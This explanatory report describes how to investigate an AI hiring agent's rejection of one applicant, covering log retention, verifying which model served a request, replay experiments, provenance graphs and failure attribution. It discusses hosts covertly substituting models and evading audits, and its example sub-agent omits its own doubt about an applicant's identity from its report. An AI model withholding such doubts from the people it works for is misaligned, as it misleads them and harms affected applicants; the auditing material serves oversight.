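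A court can override such limits. The New York Times and other news organisations, which are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, argued that chats users had deleted might contain evidence. On 13 May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had asked it to delete or that privacy laws might require it to delete. OpenAI objected that this broke its promises to users who had nothing to do with the case, but a district judge upheld the order in June.

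The order covered users of the free and paid consumer versions of ChatGPT and business customers on the standard 30-day terms. It did not affect customers with zero-retention agreements, because OpenAI had stored no logs for them. A court may likewise order the operator of a hiring agent to keep data it had promised to delete, but not text it never stored.

In October 2025 the court ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve new logs, effective 26 September. OpenAI still had to retain the logs it had already saved and keep preserving logs from accounts that the news organisations identified. In November the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and the district judge affirmed that order in January 2026. The sample came from chats between December 2022 and November 2024, a period that ended about six months before the preservation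 order began.

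## Establishing which model produced the output

Even a complete, well-protected trace may contain only a name for the model that rejected applicant 117. That name doesn't identify the model, because the company running it can give the same name to a different model or change how the same model runs.

### Why a name is not enough

Some model names are aliases, which point to whichever version the company currently prefers. Google moved its alias `gemini-flash-latest` to one model in January 2026 and to another in May. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists four updates to `chat-latest` between June and November.

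The form of a model's name doesn't reliably show whether the name will later refer to a different model. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias, while `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a fixed version. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists only one version of that model, under a name with no date. Even a name with a precise version number can be redirected. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for `gemini-3.7-flash`, which it had released eight weeks earlier, to `gemini-3.8-flash`.

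A model's behaviour can also change while its weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same. Anthropic says that its request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic may change without a change to the model's name. In September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug that had impaired how they understood images, and kept both names. An agent running on either model that misread a scanned payroll certificate on the 24th might have read it correctly on the 26th.

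Companies that host models may also quantise them, which means storing the weights at lower precision. This saves memory but slightly changes the output. The agent's operator can also change its behaviour by editing the standing instructions or tool definitions, or by adding an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained for a particular task.

### A manifest for the hiring agent

A manifest is a list of the settings and versions that together fix a configuration. Suppose the recruiter tried the agent on the same 240 applications on Tuesday, and applicant 117 made that day's shortlist. The run that rejected applicant 117 took place on Wednesday. The two manifests might look like this:

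| Field | Tuesday | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| Model requested | model-A-latest | model-A-latest |
| Model named in the response | model-A-0915 | model-A-1006 |
| Host and region | Model company, EU | Model company, EU |
| Version of the programming interface | 2026-09 | 2026-09 |
| Fingerprint of the serving set-up | 71c2 | b09e |
| Reasoning effort | High | High |
| Temperature | Not adjustable | Not adjustable |
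| Adapter | None | None |
| Hash of standing instructions | 9f3a | 9f3a |
| Hash of tool definitions | 52d0 | 52d0 |
| Scaffolding version | 4.2.1 | 4.2.1 |
| Weights and numerical precision | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

The alias moved to a new version overnight. A log that recorded only the requested name would show the same model on both days, so the recruiter would have no reason to suspect the change.

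The software should record the name and fingerprint of the model that responds to each call, because an alias can switch to a different model in the middle of a run. A sub-agent needs its own manifest. Each manifest should also point to the stored text of the instructions and tool definitions.

The manifests show that the model changed, but not that the change caused applicant 117 to lose a place. Two runs of the same configuration can also give different shortlists. Whether a new version counts as a "substantial modification" under the EU AI Act is a separate, legal question.

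### What only the model company knows

The operator can record everything it sends and receives. Google Cloud's *GenerateContentResponse* lists a model version, a response identifier and a time among the fields in each response. OpenAI's *Chat* documentation lists the responding model and, if the request specified a service tier, the tier used, which can differ from the one requested. The response identifier is worth saving because it may help the model company find any record it still has of the call.

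The operator can't see the weights, the numerical precision, the router's decisions or changes to the serving software. OpenAI's fingerprint is meant to help by identifying the configuration of the system behind the model. If the fingerprint changes, developers know that the same request may now give a different result. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated, but Microsoft still tells its customers to use it to monitor changes to the configuration.

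A fingerprint is also only as reliable as the host that reports it. vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, builds its default fingerprint from its version and a hash of the configuration, including the model and any quantisation, but whoever runs the server can replace it with any text or leave it out. The log may even name the wrong company, because many hosts use the same programming interface as OpenAI and recording software may mistake one for another, according to OpenTelemetry.

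Operators have also lost control of some settings. OpenAI doesn't let developers set the temperature of GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says the company removed the setting from its October 2026 interface, and Google deprecated it in July. The temperature still affects the output, but only the model company knows its value.

### Comparing samples of output

An auditor can check a company's claim about which model it uses by comparing the service's outputs with those expected from the named model. The model chooses its words partly at random, so individual answers won't match and the comparison has to be statistical. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a formal test for this.

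The auditor sends the same 25 or so prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, and collects about ten completions per prompt from each. For any two completions of the same prompt, the similarity S is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test combines three averages:

```
distance = S(trusted, trusted) + S(service, service) − 2 × S(trusted, service)
```

If completions match at 12 positions on average, both within each sample and between the two, the distance is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If they match at only 10 positions between the samples, the distance is 12 + 12 − 20 = 4. To check whether chance could explain a distance of 4, the auditor pools the two samples, then repeatedly splits the pool at random and recomputes the distance. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a distance at least as large as the real one, the service fails the test.

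Gao and colleagues tested this on models they had quantised or watermarked themselves. With ten completions per prompt, the median detection rate for these changes was 77.4%. The test did much worse at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It almost always detected when an entirely different model had been substituted, but the rate fell to about 75% for some pairs within Meta's Llama family.

They then tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 failed. Perplexity's version of one small model was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The paper discloses this and says the company didn't see the results before publication.

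A failed test doesn't show what the host changed or whether it meant to deceive anyone. Different serving software can also produce large distances between unmodified copies of the same model.

The test also needs a trustworthy reference to compare with. For an open model like Llama, anyone can download a copy. Outsiders have no copy of a closed model like GPT-6 Astra, so the best available reference is an earlier sample from the same service. That sample can reveal a change, but it can't show that the service was running the advertised model to begin with. The hiring agent's operator would have to collect samples regularly, say once a week, to show later that the model changed between two dates. An audit that began only after applicant 117 complained would test the current model, which may not be the one that ran on Wednesday.

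### Audits of deliberate substitution

A company that substitutes a cheaper model to save money could also try to hide the substitution. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested several methods for detecting a substitution that the company is trying to hide.

Asking models to identify themselves was unreliable. They generally gave only their family and developer, and often changed even those answers when instructed to claim another identity. Questions about size or precision got reliable answers less than 5% of the time. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's style were no better than guessing at telling four models from their quantised versions, with accuracies between 48.7% and 51.7%. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier had told different models apart about 98% of the time.

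Benchmark scores were little more informative. On one standard set of exam questions, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 78.2% at full precision and 77.8% when quantised. A dishonest company could also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model.

Cai and colleagues also found Model Equality Testing less dependable than the original results suggest. It caught quantised versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time. It did better on larger models, but when the company sent only 20% of requests to the quantised version, the detection rate fell to about 5%, the same as the false alarm rate.

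*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives a formula for the number of queries an auditor needs when a company substitutes only some of the time:

```
m = ln(1/δ) / (ε × q)
```

Here ε is the share of requests that go to the substitute, q is the chance that one answer from the substitute reveals the substitution, and δ is the acceptable risk of missing it. The chance that a single query exposes the substitution is ε × q, so the chance that m queries all miss it is roughly e^(−εqm), and setting that equal to δ gives the formula. If the company diverts 20% of requests, q is 0.3 and the auditor accepts a 5% risk, 50 queries are enough. If the company diverts 1%, the auditor needs about 1,000. False alarms raise these numbers, because a single suspicious answer is then weak evidence.

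In practice, q is hard to know in advance. When the same researchers compared a small model at 16-bit and 4-bit precision, the model and the prompts both affected how easily they could detect the difference.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that needs only one completion per prompt from the service, which should make the audit harder to recognise. According to *DiFR* (2025), the auditor typically generates 100 completions of the same prompt on a trusted copy of the model, then uses the copy's word probabilities to rank the service's answer against them. If the service is running the same model, the ranks from all the prompts should be spread evenly.

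Cai and colleagues found that log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each word, were the strongest evidence available from software. Even these varied slightly with the hardware and serving software. The auditor also needs a trusted copy of the model to compare them against, and companies can withhold them. In March 2025, OpenAI's interface could return them for the 20 most likely words at each position, but OpenAI doesn't offer them for GPT-6 Astra.

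All these tests measure how a service behaves over many requests. If the service sent 20% of requests to a substitute model, about eight of the hiring run's forty model calls would have gone to it, but the audit wouldn't show which eight, or whether they included the call that wrote the shortlist. *DiFR* distinguishes these tests from checks that use the same random seed as the service. Knowing the seed removes most of the randomness, so an auditor with a trusted copy of the model might be able to check a single stored answer.

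### Hardware attestation

Attestation can tie a particular answer to a particular model. The company runs the model inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the processor that even the machine's owner can't inspect or alter. The chip signs a measurement of both the weights and the software, and anyone with the published hash of the genuine weights can check it against the measurement.

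Cai and colleagues measured how much the protection slowed a small Llama model on a single Nvidia H100 chip. With 64 simultaneous requests, the model generated about 3% fewer tokens per second, a modest loss for a busy service that is paid by the token. With only one request at a time, the loss was 15%. The wait for the first token rose by 9% to 16%.

The main obstacle in 2025 was adoption. The company has to offer attestation, and auditors need serving software they can inspect and a trustworthy source for the hash of the model's weights. They also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. A company that keeps its weights secret could publish only their hash, which would let outsiders confirm that the model was the same on two different days without learning anything else about it.

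The operator has to collect the signed measurement during the run and store it with the response. Attesting the servers today proves nothing about the model the company used weeks ago to reject applicant 117. The operator also has to bind the measurement to the response. Otherwise, a router could direct the auditor to an attested machine and send the applicant's data to another one.

### After a model is retired

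Companies withdraw old models to free up capacity for new ones, often within months of a decision that somebody might want to contest. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, and requests to the model fail once it is retired. On 30 September 2026 it announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, so an applicant who complained in December could not have the decision replayed through Anthropic's own interface. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they operate on their clouds, so a version that Anthropic has retired may still be available there.

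OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but preview models may get as little as two weeks. Some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown. A customer's fine-tuned version stops working when OpenAI retires its base model.

An error message is better for an investigator than a redirect to a newer model. Someone who replays a run on `gemini-3.7-flash` today will get an answer from its successor, and may not notice unless they check the version named in the response.

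Once the model is no longer available, the investigator can still read the trace, check whether the hiring criteria support the stated reason, and confirm that the memory note was in the context. Records of other runs on the same version may show how often it rejected people with employment gaps, though those applicants may have differed in other ways. Replaying the run on a newer model only shows what that model would do.

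A genuine replay would need the company's help. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights for the long term and hopes to make past models available again, but it hasn't given a date. An operator that receives a retirement notice should therefore replay any contested runs before the retirement date and save the results.

An operator that archives a downloadable model's weights, any adapter and the serving software has no deadline for replaying a prompt. Even then, the replay may not reproduce the original text word for word. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several hosts of two open models, with random word choice switched off, and the hosts' answers never exactly matched those from the copies the researchers ran themselves.

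## Testing a suspected cause by running the agent again

Suppose the operator kept a full trace and the model version that rejected applicant 117 is still available. The investigator suspects that the web-search report caused the rejection. In that report, the sub-agent wrote that it had found no payroll certificate for the applicant, although the application lists one. To test this, the investigator can restore the agent to its state just before it wrote the shortlist, remove the report, and see whether it still rejects the applicant.

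### One change, many runs

A single rerun proves little, because agents often reach a different result when nothing has changed. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) took 54 runs in which teams of agents had completed a task and repeated each one three times with the same settings. Of the 162 reruns, 85 failed. If the investigator reruns the agent once without the report and applicant 117 makes the shortlist, the applicant might also have made it in a rerun with the report.

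The investigator therefore needs two sets of replays:

1. Restore the recorded state at a step before the suspected cause could take effect.
2. Let the agent continue with the item in place, many times, and count how often the outcome occurs.
3. Restore the same state, remove or change the item, and count again over as many runs.

The effect of the item is the difference between the two rates:

```
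effect = P(outcome | item present) − P(outcome | item absent)
```

Say the agent rejects applicant 117 in 18 of 20 replays with the report and in 5 of 20 without it. The effect is 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65. With so few runs, chance could account for part of that, so the investigator should give a 95% interval as well:

```
standard error = √(0.90 × 0.10 / 20 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 20) ≈ 0.118
interval       = 0.65 ± 1.96 × 0.118, or about 0.42 to 0.88
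```

This formula is rough for samples of 20. Newcombe's method, which suits small samples better, gives an interval of about 0.35 to 0.81. By either method, the report made rejection much more likely. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many runs.

The rate with the item present also has to come from replays, because the original run is only one case and restarting an agent may itself change what it does. Canale and Soulis (2026) call this control a placebo in *ReplayRCA*. They measure how often replacing one action makes a failed run succeed, then subtract the success rate when they restart the run with the agent's original action. They began with 78 failures that had recurred in at least two of three fresh attempts, but discarded 16 because the agent recovered without help in more than a fifth of the restarts.

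Testing more suspected causes raises the chance of a false alarm. An investigator who tests ten harmless items, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, has about a 40% chance of wrongly identifying at least one as a cause. It's safer to name the suspected causes in advance, or to confirm any surprising result with new runs.

### Why identical inputs give different outputs

Most of the variation comes from the model's random choice of words. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely token (a word or part of a word), so the same prompt should always give the same text. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) shows that it often doesn't. The company sent a large open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102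 tokens. At the 103rd, they split: 992 responses gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

The cause is rounding. A computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is lost to rounding, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. To save time, a server processes many customers' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects how it groups the additions for each request. An answer can therefore depend on how busy the server was. The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and everything after that token may then differ. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the number and version of the processors also affect the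 output, and models that reason at length are especially sensitive.

Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by rewriting the calculations so that the order of additions stays the same whatever the batch size. All 1,000 texts then matched. In a separate speed test, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with an improved version of the fix, compared with 26 seconds normally.

Two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, have since added modes based on this idea, but these don't always work. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the raw scores a model gives to each possible next token. For a small Llama model, vLLM's mode passed every comparison. For a small Gemma model, both programs' modes produced mismatches in every kind of test. One test compared the scores a model gave while writing a text with those it gave when reading the same text back as input. This test is particularly relevant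 to replay because a model also reads its earlier text back when an investigator restarts an agent partway through. One SGLang configuration matched in only 3 of 384 cases. The team's own system, which they partly proved consistent using formal methods, passed all 5,488 comparisons.

The slowdown from requiring consistent output has been shrinking. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how a single request that needed consistency could slow a whole batch, cutting throughput by 56%. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the built-in modes.

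These methods only help an operator whose model company offers them. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) re-sent identical requests with the same random seed to a hosted model, and none of the four pairs of responses they could compare matched. On a server they controlled, the responses matched for all 34 calls. The sample is small, but an investigator testing a hosted hiring agent should expect to run it many times and compare how often the outcome occurs with and without the suspected cause.

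Even a perfectly repeatable agent would need several runs. If it always rejects applicant 117 with the report and never without it, the cause may be the report's contents or just the slight change in the prompt. Listing the applicants in another order might also have changed the result. Varying such details across the replays shows whether the report still has the same effect.

### Checking the restored state

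Before changing anything, the investigator should restore the agent's state, let it continue, and measure how closely the new run matches the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that every claim about causes should come with this rate of agreement, which they call a replay certificate. They surveyed existing replay methods and found none that reported one.

Their experiment shows how restoring a saved state can fail unnoticed. They saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools failed at random, and used a fixed script in place of a model so that nothing else would vary. The restored copies had the same hash as the saved states. Yet when 5% of tool calls failed, 9 of the 24 continuations differed from the original, and when 20% failed, 20 of the 24 did. The snapshots had left out the current position in the random number sequence that determined which calls failed. Saving that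 position as well removed every difference. Comparing the restored copies only with each other would have missed the fault, because they all started from the same wrong position and behaved identically.

The rate also depends on what counts as agreement. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, re-executed the recorded code of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. When the printed output, database changes and test results all had to match, 42 runs counted as reproduced. Resetting the random-number generator before each step raised that to 68. When only the database changes and test results had to match, 66 runs counted without the reset and 70 with it. In one case, two reconstructions passed every check, but a further program that reused an old login worked in only one of them.

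An agent may make the same decision each time it runs but use a different sequence of tools to reach it. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) found that one financial agent set-up made the same decision in every trial for 84% of cases, but used the same tools in the same order for only 26%. For applicant 117, the outcome of interest is the rejection, so a replay that ends in rejection should count as repeating the outcome even if it words the reason differently. An investigator asking whether the agent would have checked the certificate, however, needs to compare the tool calls.

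Speed is unlikely to prevent these tests. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes a system that saves an agent's files and running programs in about 11 milliseconds and restores them in about 2, by storing only what has changed. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) reports that recording each model call, tool call or routing decision adds 23 microseconds. Its replays were identical across 20 repetitions, which shows that the recording works, but the models were simulated, so the test doesn't show whether a real model would repeat its output.

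### Recorded results or fresh calls

During a replay, a tool call can return the result saved in the trace or call the real tool again. Using saved results keeps them the same as in the original run. If a new web search returns different pages, the investigator can't tell whether those pages or the missing report changed the agent's output. In one of Luan and colleagues' replays, a request to Wikipedia that had originally succeeded failed with a "too many requests" error.

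Saved results don't work when the agent makes a new request. Without the report, the agent may well order another certificate check. Returning the saved report would put back the item that the investigator removed, while returning an error message might lead the agent to mark down everyone whose certificate it couldn't verify. The investigator should set a rule for handling such requests beforehand, apply it to both sets of runs, and state how often it was used.

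Replay tools tend to stop when a run departs from the record. Luan and colleagues' SymTrace compares each request with the saved one and ends the replay at the first mismatch. Chronicle counts how often each recorded step occurs, so it detects an extra search but may miss two steps that swapped order. Stopping is better than returning the wrong answer, but if the investigator excludes the stopped runs, the remaining ones will be those most like the original.

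A common compromise is to use saved results up to the point of the change and live calls after it. With this method, SymTrace reproduced the original failure in 81% of attempts, compared with 68% for complete reruns, as judged by a language model. The advantage was about 10 percentage points when only two or three steps used saved results and 26 points when at least nine did. Complete reruns make sense when the goal is instead to find out what the agent would do today.

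Some actions must not happen again. If each replay includes the step that notifies unsuccessful applicants, 40 replays could send applicant 117 another 40 rejection emails. Chawla and Koul recommend a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment, for any tool that can do damage. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) does not cover real tools with side effects. A sandbox can record that the agent tried to send an email but not how a person would have replied, so the investigator has to guess when the outcome depends on someone else's reaction. The investigator also has to reset the sandbox after every run, or a memory note that the agent writes in the first replay will influence the second.

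### What to put in the gap

Deleting the report leaves a trace in which the agent asked for a certificate check and got no result. The model may have been trained on few such traces, and its response to the missing result could be mistaken for an effect of the report. The deletion also shortens the prompt, which can itself change the output.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp suggest a placebo text of the same length with neutral content. The choice of replacement determines what the test measures:

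| Replacement for the report | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Having a report at all |
| A report of equal length that leaves out applicant 117 | What the report said about this applicant |
| The same report, with the certificate found | The missing certificate |
| The same report, as a message from the recruiter | The source of the information |

The third row is the most useful to applicant 117, who wants to know whether a correct report would have put them on the shortlist. The fourth row matters because models treat the same words differently depending on where they come from. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which models were 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to correct a wrong claim when it was presented as someone else's rather than as their own thinking.

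A replacement can also contradict the rest of the state. If the agent has already entered "certificate not found" in the applicant's file, a corrected report will conflict with that entry. The investigator then has to restart from before the entry or correct the file too. Removing single passages from a document or changing an agent's goal causes similar difficulties.

### Causes that back each other up

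Removing one item at a time can miss a cause. In a variant of the example, the memory note about career gaps and the web report are each enough to get applicant 117 rejected. Removing only one of them still leads to a rejection, so the investigator would wrongly clear both. Philosophers call this overdetermination. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) gives the example of two arsonists who each drop a match when one match would have been enough. The fire would still have happened if only one of them had dropped a match, yet each is a cause.

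The remedy is to remove the items together as well as separately. The table shows invented results for this variant and for the opposite one, in which the agent rejects the applicant only when it has both items:

| Memory note | Web report | Rejections in 20 runs, either is enough | Rejections in 20 runs, both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 19 | 19 |
| Removed | Present | 19 | 4 |
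| Present | Removed | 19 | 4 |
| Removed | Removed | 4 | 4 |

In the first variant, the note and the report each have an effect of zero while the other is present and 0.75 once the other is removed. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes a definition that counts something as a cause if it is a necessary part of a set that is enough to produce the outcome. The note and the report both qualify, because the application usually leads to rejection when combined with either one but usually doesn't on its own. *AUDITA* (2026), which assigns responsibility within groups of agents, gives each of two such causes a responsibility of one half.

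When both items are needed, testing them one at a time overstates their combined effect. Removing either one lowers the rate by 0.75, so the separate effects add up to 1.5, but removing both also lowers it by only 0.75. Shah divides the total effect among the items using Shapley values, which average an item's contribution over every order in which the items could be added. In a simulated failure that needed two bad steps and had a true total effect of 0.91, the method assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to those steps and almost nothing to an irrelevant third step.

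The note and the report each get a share of 0.375 in both variants, but the remedies differ. If both items are needed, correcting one will protect the next applicant. If either is enough, the operator has to correct both. The investigator should therefore publish all four rates and not just the shares. Testing every combination takes many more runs as the number of suspects grows. Ten items have 1,024 combinations, or 20,480 runs at 20 each, so in practice investigators test a sample of combinations or only the few that seem plausible from the trace.

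In a related pattern called preemption, one cause produces the outcome before a second cause can. Suppose the agent screens the applicants twice. It drops applicant 117 in the first round because of the note, but would otherwise have done so in the second because of the report. Removing the note doesn't change the final list, even though the note caused the rejection. The investigator can see the note's effect by checking the first-round result, since applicant 117 passes that round without the note. A definition of causation by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern also identifies the note as the cause, by holding other facts as they were in the actual run. The second round never considered applicant 117 in that run, so the investigator keeps it from doing so in the replay, removes the note, and finds that the applicant stays on the list.

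### A tendency and a single case

An effect of 0.65 describes what the agent tends to do from this state. Applicant 117 wants to know why one rejection happened, and the effect alone can't establish that the report caused it, because the agent sometimes rejects the applicant without the report too.

The rejection rates with and without the report limit how likely it is that the report made the difference. Imagine 100 pairs of runs, one with the report and one without, where both runs in a pair share the same random choices. The agent rejects the applicant in 90 of the runs with the report and 25 of the runs without it. At most 25 of the 90 rejections would have happened anyway, so at least 65 depended on the report. Only 10 pairs have no rejection with the report, so at least 15 pairs must have a rejection both with and without it. That leaves at most 75 rejections that depended on the report.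 The chance that the report made the difference in the actual run is therefore between 65/90 and 75/90, or 72% to 83%. Uncertainty about the two rates widens that range.

To be more precise, the investigator would have to know what the same random choices would have produced without the report. A model's choice of token can be represented as adding a random number to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) proposes changing the input while reusing the same random numbers. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) shows how to infer values consistent with the text the model produced when nobody saved the original numbers.

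But the result depends on that representation, because other random mechanisms would give the same probabilities and different counterfactuals. This one favours the original wording. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) objects that it always raises the probability of the token the model chose, which could make the report look less important than it was. The method also needs the model's log probabilities. If the model company withholds them, replay can give applicant 117 only the range from the two rates.

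## Tracing tool calls and the work of other agents

Replaying the run can show that the certificate report led the agent to reject applicant 117, but not how a false statement got into that report. To find out, the investigator has to trace the report back to the search it was based on, and that search back to the request that prompted it. A log contains all three but lists entries in chronological order, so hundreds of unrelated lines may separate them.

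### From a log to a dependency graph

Say applicant 117's name is Robin Meyer. In shortened form, the log entries about this applicant are:

```
1  main agent   reads application 117: "Robin Meyer, Leeds, payroll certificate 2022"
2  main agent   asks sub-agent: "Check the payroll certificate of Robin Meyer"
3  sub-agent    web_search("Robin Meyer payroll certificate")
4  web_search   returns a profile: "Robin Meyer, bookkeeper, Cardiff", no certificates
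5  sub-agent    working notes: "This may be a different Robin Meyer"
6  sub-agent    tells main agent: "Robin Meyer: no payroll certificate found"
7  main agent   writes a shortlist without applicant 117
```

A dependency graph shows which items fed into which others. The investigator can build much of it by looking in earlier outputs for the values in each tool call's arguments. Here the search terms repeat the name in the main agent's request, which repeats the name in the application. Unusual values are the best evidence. If a call contains the same 30-character file identifier as an earlier result, the call almost certainly reused that result, but a number like 4 could have come from many places.

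Linking results to later claims is harder because a model often rewords its source. The profile lists no certificates, while the sub-agent reported finding none, so a person or another model has to compare the meanings. The investigator also needs the sender, recipient and exact delivered text of each message between agents, which the software can log.

| From | To | Evidence | Type of link |
|---|---|---|---|
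| Application 117 | Request to the sub-agent | Same name | Inferred from matching text |
| Request to the sub-agent | Search terms | Same name, same certificate | Inferred from matching text |
| Search | Profile | The call returned this result | Recorded |
| Profile | Sub-agent's message | Similar meaning | Inferred by comparison |
| Sub-agent's message | Main agent's context | Logged delivery | Recorded |
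| Sub-agent's message | Shortlist | None in the text | Needs a replay |

The gaps in this graph explain the error. "Leeds" appears only in the application, so the search could not distinguish the applicant from other people called Robin Meyer, and it returned somebody in Cardiff. The sub-agent wrote in its notes that this might be the wrong person but left that out of its message. The last row is unresolved because the stated reason for the rejection mentions only experience. Even if the report decided the case, comparing texts would not connect it with the shortlist.

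### Rebuilding the graph automatically

PROV-AGENT records its graph while the agent works. Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTrails*, present a prototype that reconstructs one afterwards from an ordinary log, without any change to the agent's software. It works in three stages:

1. The program extracts identifying strings from each tool result, such as file names, web addresses and storage identifiers. If a later call's arguments contain one of them, it draws an edge from the result to the call.
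2. It lists weaker candidates, where a result and a later call share search terms, table columns or other values.
3. A language model reviews the draft graph and proposes changes. The program accepts only those that refer to existing items, respect the order of time and keep to the graph's format.

The three kinds of edge remain distinguishable, so an auditor who distrusts the language model can leave out its additions.

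The prototype can also merge the graphs of several runs. Wu and colleagues did this for three analyses of the same cancer data and found that the highest-scoring one went fairly directly from the data to the result, while the others made extra tool calls. The recruiter could compare Tuesday's run, which shortlisted applicant 117, with Wednesday's to see whether both relied on the certificate check.

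Nobody yet knows how accurate these graphs are. Wu and colleagues annotated only 10 traces by hand, with 234 correct edges, and call the first results promising without giving figures. They haven't tested very long traces or large collections. Every step in the graph is a tool call, so there is no obvious place for the notes in which the sub-agent raised its doubt. A program that treats personal names as identifying strings could also repeat the sub-agent's mistake by linking the Cardiff profile to every later call about applicant 117.

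### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow tracking follows data as a program runs. The software labels each item with its source, and when a step combines items, the output gets all their labels. If a payroll program adds a salary from one file to a bonus from another, the total carries both files' labels. Computer security researchers developed the idea in the 1970s. The survey by Wang and colleagues cites two recent systems that apply it to AI agents, FIDES and NeuroTaint. FIDES is a defence that tracks where untrusted data goes, including text that might contain hidden instructions. Both systems were described in preprints that had not been peer reviewed at the time of the survey.

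Ordinary code specifies which inputs go into which output, but any word in a language model's context can affect any word the model writes. Suppose the main agent writes the shortlist with 240 applications, the criteria, the memory note and the certificate report in its context. The cautious approach is to attach every input's label to everything the model writes, so each of the five names gets 243 labels. This misses nothing, but it doesn't help the investigator narrow down the causes.

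The software could instead carry a label forward only when the output visibly reuses the source, but it would then lose the label as soon as the model paraphrased. "No certificates" might become "qualifications unconfirmed" and then a lower place in the ranking, which shares no words with the profile. The memory note could keep applicant 117 off the list even if none of its words appeared in any output.

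Smaller contexts ease the problem. If the agent scores each applicant in a separate call, that call needs only the applicant's application, the criteria, the memory note and the applicant's certificate report, so the score carries four labels. An ordinary program can then sort the scores. Applicant 117's final place still depends on the other applicants' scores, but the investigator has only four items to test as causes of 117's own score.

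Labels can also preserve a warning that a summary leaves out. If the software marks the profile "identity unconfirmed" and copies that mark to whatever the sub-agent writes after reading it, the warning reaches the main agent's software even though the sub-agent's message doesn't mention it. The software could then hold the rejection until someone checks the identity.

### Errors passed between agents

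Such errors account for a large share of failures when agents work together. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cites MAST, a study that identified 14 types of failure in more than 1,600 traces. In that study, poor coordination and faulty system design did as much harm as mistakes by individual models.

An error can also surface long after the step that caused it. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) describes a team of agents asked to find the region with the highest infant formula sales in the first quarter of 2024. The web-browsing agent fetched a file with the wrong date at step 2, but the evidence appeared only at step 11, and the team's final answer was wrong. When the researchers asked a small general-purpose model to find the fault, it attributed the failure to a code error at step 6.

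The main agent in the hiring run couldn't have found the mistake by rereading the message it received, because "no payroll certificate found" is clear and plausible. The problem is visible only in the profile and the sub-agent's notes, so the operator has to keep the sub-agent's whole trace, not just its answer. It would also help if sub-agents returned the source and a yes-or-no answer to "identity confirmed?" in separate fields. A program could then reject a response with an empty field, whereas a model can easily drop a doubt that is written into a sentence.

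### Finding the responsible step

An investigator can follow seven log entries by hand, but a run may have thousands. Researchers have therefore tested whether language models can read the log of a failed run and identify the agent and the step responsible. They usually ask the model to find the "decisive error", which Zhang and colleagues define as the earliest action whose correction would turn failure into success.

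Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents. Software designed the teams in 126 runs, and people designed them in the other 58. Annotators marked one responsible agent and one decisive step in each run. At the benchmark's release, the highest accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step. The agent is easier to identify because a team has only a few members, while a run can have dozens of steps.

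Human labelling is slow, so Zhang and colleagues automated it for AgenTracer. For each failed run, a language model that knew the right answer proposed a correction to the first step, and the system replayed the rest. If the run still failed, the model moved on to the next step, until a correction led to success. The team also corrupted steps in successful runs and kept the runs that then failed. Together, the two methods produced more than 2,000 labelled runs, which the team used to train a small model, Qwen3-8B, to find decisive errors.

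The published procedure replays each correction only once, so a replay that succeeds by chance can make an irrelevant step look decisive. Because the search starts at the beginning and stops at the first success, these mistakes would put the label on too early a step.

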